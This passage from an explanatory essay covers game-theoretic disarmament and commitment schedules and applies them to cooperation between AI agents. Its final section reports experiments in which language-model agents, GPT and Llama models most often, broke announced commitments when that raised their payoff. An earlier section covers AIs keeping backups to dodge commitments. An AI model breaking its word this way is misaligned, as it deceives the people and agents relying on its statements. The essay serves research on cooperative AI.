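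Geffner and colleagues therefore cap how much a player can promise in each round, and let any player end the promises after any round. If the cap is small enough, no single round can remove the equilibrium that the players use to punish a deviation. In one of their examples, a player promises 6 in six instalments of 1. The cap protects players from someone who promises too much at once, whereas small cuts in a disarmament game protect the player who makes them. The number of rounds grows in proportion to one over the cap, because the cap is fixed. It grows differently in a disarmament game, where the cuts shrink along with the holdings.

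### The shortest schedule

The algorithm finds a schedule quickly, but the schedule is not the shortest one and stops slightly short of the target. Deng and Conitzer also ask how many removals, not counting passes, players need to reach a target exactly in a Nash equilibrium. In the game with only x, no finite number is enough. Exact schedules can exist when the players also hold deterrents they do not want to use.

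For two players the problem is easy (Theorem 7). Each player sorts their resources by what they do:

- Resources that hurt neither player go first, since they deter nobody.
- Resources that do not benefit their owner go last, since they deter the opponent without tempting the owner.
- Among resources that benefit the owner and hurt the opponent, the player first drops those with the highest gain to the owner per unit of harm to the opponent. In each turn the player continues until the opponent's security level reaches the target.

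The last rule removes as much temptation as possible for each unit of deterrence given up. Suppose player 0 holds A, which gives them 3 and lowers the opponent's payoff by 2, and B, which gives them 1 and lowers the opponent's payoff by the same amount. Player 1 holds C, which gives them 2 and lowers the opponent's payoff by 5. The target is for neither player to use any resource. In the first turn, player 0 can safely give up 2 units of deterrence by dropping either A or B.

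If A is removed first, player 0 can gain only 1 by stopping, and player 1 can safely cut C to a fifth. But if B is removed first, player 0 can still gain 3, and player 1 can safely cut C only to three fifths. This game has no exact schedule, but the rule greatly affects how many moves an approximate one takes. Getting every resource below 1% takes 7 moves if A is removed first and 21 if B is.

Divisibility also removes the difficulty from the game built on the numbers 3, 5 and 6, where player 0 had to begin by dropping weights totaling exactly 8. With fractions, player 0 can drop the weight of 6 and 40% of the weight of 5, and a combination like this exists whatever the numbers are.

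With many players, finding the minimum number of removals is strongly NP-complete, even if each player has only one resource (Theorem 8). Players with a single resource don't have to choose which one to cut, but they still have to decide who cuts when and by how much, and each cut affects several players at once. In the three-player game above, a single cut that was too large left the other two players unable to move.

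## What the results say about commitments between AI agents

Conitzer later applied the idea to AI in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), which lists ways AI agents could come to cooperate when their interests conflict. Some are familiar, such as repeated play, and others are available only to software, such as reading each other's source code. Disarmament comes second, after repeated play, because repetition doesn't help in a conflict that happens only once, such as a nuclear war.

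Their opening example shows that even nearly aligned agents can need such help. Two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. Each gets a payoff equal to the lower of the two qualities, plus a bonus of 4 if it alone chose the lower quality, or 2 if both chose the same. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But either could get 10 by switching to 6. The other would then prefer 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2 each. The 2017 folk theorem covers this game. Because an agent can guarantee itself only 2, the two can reach 9 each if they cap the probabilities of their choices in small enough steps.

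Caps seemed contrived for people, who would have to wait for cloudy days. Conitzer and Oesterheld think caps suit AI better, because agents can take turns committing lines of code that rule out some mixed strategies.

### Cooperating one line at a time

Conitzer's undated slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, give an example in which two agents, Red and Blue, play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. Before playing, the agents take turns adding a line to their own programs. Each line makes the program cooperate with probability 40% and otherwise go on to the next line. A program that runs out of lines defects.

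After the first line, Red defects with probability 0.6. If Blue refuses to add the second line, Blue gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 from full cooperation.

Conitzer's calculation covers only this first refusal, but the later ones are easy to check. An agent's payoff is 2, plus its own probability of defecting, minus twice the other agent's probability of defecting. Defecting therefore changes the payoffs in the same way as using a divisible resource that gives its user 1 and takes 2 from the opponent.

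| Last line added | Red defects with probability | Blue defects with probability | Payoff to the next agent if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | Red: 1 |
| Line 1, by Red | 0.6 | 1 | Blue: 1.8 |
| Line 2, by Blue | 0.6 | 0.6 | Red: 1.4 |
| Line 3, by Red | 0.36 | 0.6 | Blue: 1.88 |
| Line 4, by Blue | 0.36 | 0.36 | Red: 1.64 |

Refusing never yields more than 2, however long the programs get. Lines that cooperate with probability 0.6 would fail immediately, because Red's first line would leave Red defecting with probability 0.4, and Blue could refuse and get 2.2.

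After ten lines each, both agents' probability of defecting is below 1%. If the agents fix the number of lines at ten in advance, neither can gain more than about 0.004 by stopping early. If they end the process at random instead, lines of 40% work as long as the chance of ending after each line is at most one in six.

### Permanent and visible removal

In the model, each player gives things up permanently and in full view of the other. Deng and Conitzer left imperfect observation and re-arming to future research. Both problems arise with software. As *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes, commitments made in code can fail when others cannot fully inspect the code, or when its owner can change it after the inspection. An agent can also delete an option but keep a backup, or run a second copy that still has the option. Code therefore binds an agent only if something outside the agent's control,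 such as a server that both sides trust, holds the program and runs it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a weaker requirement, that others can tell from watching the game whether an agent kept its commitment. A contract or the agent's reputation can then enforce the commitment. A promise never to take a certain action meets this requirement, because anyone can see the action if it happens. A promise to cap an action's probability doesn't, because if Red promises to defect with probability at most 0.6 and then defects, nobody can tell whether it broke the promise.

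Public randomness would solve this problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players draw lots with a physical or cryptographic coin toss that everyone can observe, and the same device would let others check whether Red had followed its program. Without it, outsiders would have the most trouble checking the kind of commitment that seems most natural for software.

### When players can rebuild what they gave up

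*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a game in which disarmament is reversible. The game adapts Diplomacy, a board game in which countries use military units to capture supply centers. In this version, a country earns points each year equal to the number of centers it holds minus the number of its units. Disbanding units therefore raises its score, unless another country takes advantage of it. A country that has disbanded units can build new ones in a later winter.

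Deng and Conitzer prove their result for a simplified map with at least six countries. Each country takes one neutral center next to its home, and in the winter of an agreed year they disband everything at once. If one country breaks the plan, the others occupy its centers. The plan is a Nash equilibrium for every choice of year except one, and an earlier year is better for everyone. The exception is the winter with exactly two years left, when a country that breaks the plan has time to capture enough undefended centers but the others do not have time to retaliate.

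When weapons are removed permanently, each player has to keep some to deter cheating until the other has disarmed far enough, so the schedules proceed in steps. Here, all countries can disarm completely in one step because they can rebuild their forces to punish a cheat. But the punishment takes time, and several countries have to coordinate it. If they wait until the final winter to disarm, nobody has time to rebuild and attack, so they don't need to coordinate punishment, but they earn points only in the last year.

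If two AI agents could each restore code they had deleted, much would depend on whether the victim could restore its own code before the damage was done. The theorem does not cover this case, since it requires at least six players.

### Known payoffs, interacting options and stalling

A schedule also depends on knowing how much the other agent would gain by stopping. If Red believes a lone defection is worth 3 to Blue but it is actually worth 3.3, Blue will still add its first two lines, then gain by refusing the third. Smaller steps leave more room for error. Lines of 40% work as long as a lone defection is worth no more than 3.2, and lines of 10% work up to 3.8. But with lines of 10%, each agent needs 44 lines instead of ten to bring its probability of defecting below 1%. If a lone defection is worth more than 4, no step size leads to full cooperation.

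The 2017 folk theorem for two players holds for any table of payoffs, so it does not depend on the assumption that resources do not interact. Deng and Conitzer say it is not clear how to extend that theorem to more players or to subgame-perfect equilibrium. Their 2018 theorem does both, but the published proof covers only cases where the effects of resources add together. The results therefore offer the least support for commitments among large groups of agents whose capabilities interact, for instance when one agent's data is useful only with another's computing power.

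In the two-player model, an agent that removes nothing ends the disarmament immediately. Real agents could stall instead, hoping that the other will give up more. Stalling does not help if the other agent stops too, because both then keep what they hold now, and the security level measures what the stalling agent can get from that position. With three or more players, agents can already wait by using the Pass move.

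### Choosing among outcomes

Even when a good schedule exists, agents may not follow it, because not disarming is always an equilibrium in the resource games and many different targets can be reachable. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the choice among equilibria "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem", and look for commitments that help the players whichever outcome they would otherwise have reached. Such a commitment, called a safe Pareto improvement, leaves everyone at least as well off as without it and can make someone better off.

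In Deng and Conitzer's example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a contract lawyer and can hide loopholes in the text, which always benefits her. Bob expects this and insists on a simple contract, which limits the loopholes but leaves both of them less flexibility. The table shows their payoffs, with Alice's first.

| Alice's demand | Bob's demand is low | Bob's demand is medium | Bob's demand is high |
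|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Medium** | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **High** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose Alice promises their whole social circle that she will not use loopholes, and breaking the promise would cost her more than the loopholes are worth. Bob no longer needs a simple contract. With a more flexible one, every payoff in the table rises by exactly 1. The negotiation is otherwise the same, so Alice and Bob should make the same demands as before, and both gain 1 whatever those demands are. (In the published table, Bob's payoffs are the same under either kind of contract once the loopholes are gone, so strictly speaking Bob must also have some small reason to prefer flexibility.)

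Alice disarms alone and in one step, and needs no threat to make it worthwhile. But such opportunities can be hard to find. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and checking a proposed one is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure (the graph isomorphism problem). Checking is that hard even if only one player gives up a single action. If the number of actions the players may give up has a fixed limit, finding an improvement is no harder than checking one, because there are few enough combinations to try them all.

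Whether an improvement is safe and whether players can reach it are separate questions. In the prisoner's dilemma, jointly removing Defect is a safe improvement because it raises each player's payoff from 1 to 2, but players who take turns can reach it only in small steps. Safety also doesn't determine which improvement to choose, since several may be safe and the players may prefer different ones.

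### Locking in a conflict

Binding commitments can also make conflict worse. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, and conflict follows.

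The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that it is enough to make each commitment lapse if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one. An AI may keep its own demand unconditional because it reasons that the other side would demand more if it knew the demand could be revoked.

This cannot happen in the resource model, where nobody can give up the option of restraint. That restriction is realistic for weapons, but a program can be written to delete a restrained option as easily as an aggressive one. In the version of Chicken described earlier, suppose driver A deletes the option to swerve. If B sees this in time, B swerves, and A gets 2. If both delete the option before seeing the other's move, they crash and get −10 each. The 2017 and 2018 models avoid this problem by having players take turns and see every move immediately.

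Small steps offer some protection, and the best evidence comes from Geffner and colleagues. In nearly all games, their capped promises of payment repair the damage that a single round of unlimited promises can do. With capped promises, players who start from any Nash equilibrium that survives small changes to the payoffs can reach the highest total payoff. They can divide it in any way that gives each of them more than that equilibrium did, without relying on empty threats.

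The exceptions are games where a player is exactly indifferent at the starting equilibrium. In one example, both players get 5 at that equilibrium and could get 6 each elsewhere. But neither would lose anything by switching actions, so the first player can destroy the equilibrium with one tiny promise and then end the promises. The only equilibrium left gives the first player about 9 and the second about 2. If the starting equilibrium gave each player 5.5, the tie would disappear and small steps would work again.

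Geffner and colleagues also argue that a bad equilibrium in their game cannot be much worse than the original one, because any player can end the promises after the first capped round. A similar cap would reduce the harm from two AIs committing at the same moment, since neither could lock in much before seeing what the other had done. But this requires that neither AI be able to exceed the cap, and an AI that can lock in its whole demand at once may prefer to do so.

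### Experiments with AI agents

Searches found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which language-model agents permanently give up options. In the 2023 *Welfare Diplomacy* experiments, agents built on models such as GPT-4 disarmed but could rearm later. Most did well together by demilitarizing, but opponents designed to exploit them could easily take advantage of them.

More recent experiments show why it matters whether a commitment is binding. For *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), researchers assigned public announcements to language models in six one-shot games, then let each model choose its action in private, with no penalty for breaking its word. Frontier models readily broke their word when that raised their payoff. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports widely differing rates of broken commitments over ten rounds of several games. In the diner's dilemma, where people who split a restaurant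 bill are tempted to order expensive dishes, a GPT model broke its commitments about 97% of the time and a Claude model about 27%. In a public goods game, the GPT model's rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, while a Llama model's stayed close to 88%.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas. All six consistently defected when they played once without any added mechanism. The study then added repetition, reputation, contracts for payments, or a mediator to whom players could hand over their decision. The binding arrangements, contracts and mediators, produced the most cooperation. Conitzer co-wrote the paper, but it did not test disarmament. All four mechanisms leave players free to act as they could in the original game.

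*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to binding restrictions on actions. Its agents learn by trial and error and are not language models. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment forces them to act as proposed. Otherwise, none of them is bound. No agent therefore has to go first and trust the others to follow. The agents learned to cooperate faster and earned more than agents trained with rival methods, including ones based on contracts and mediators.
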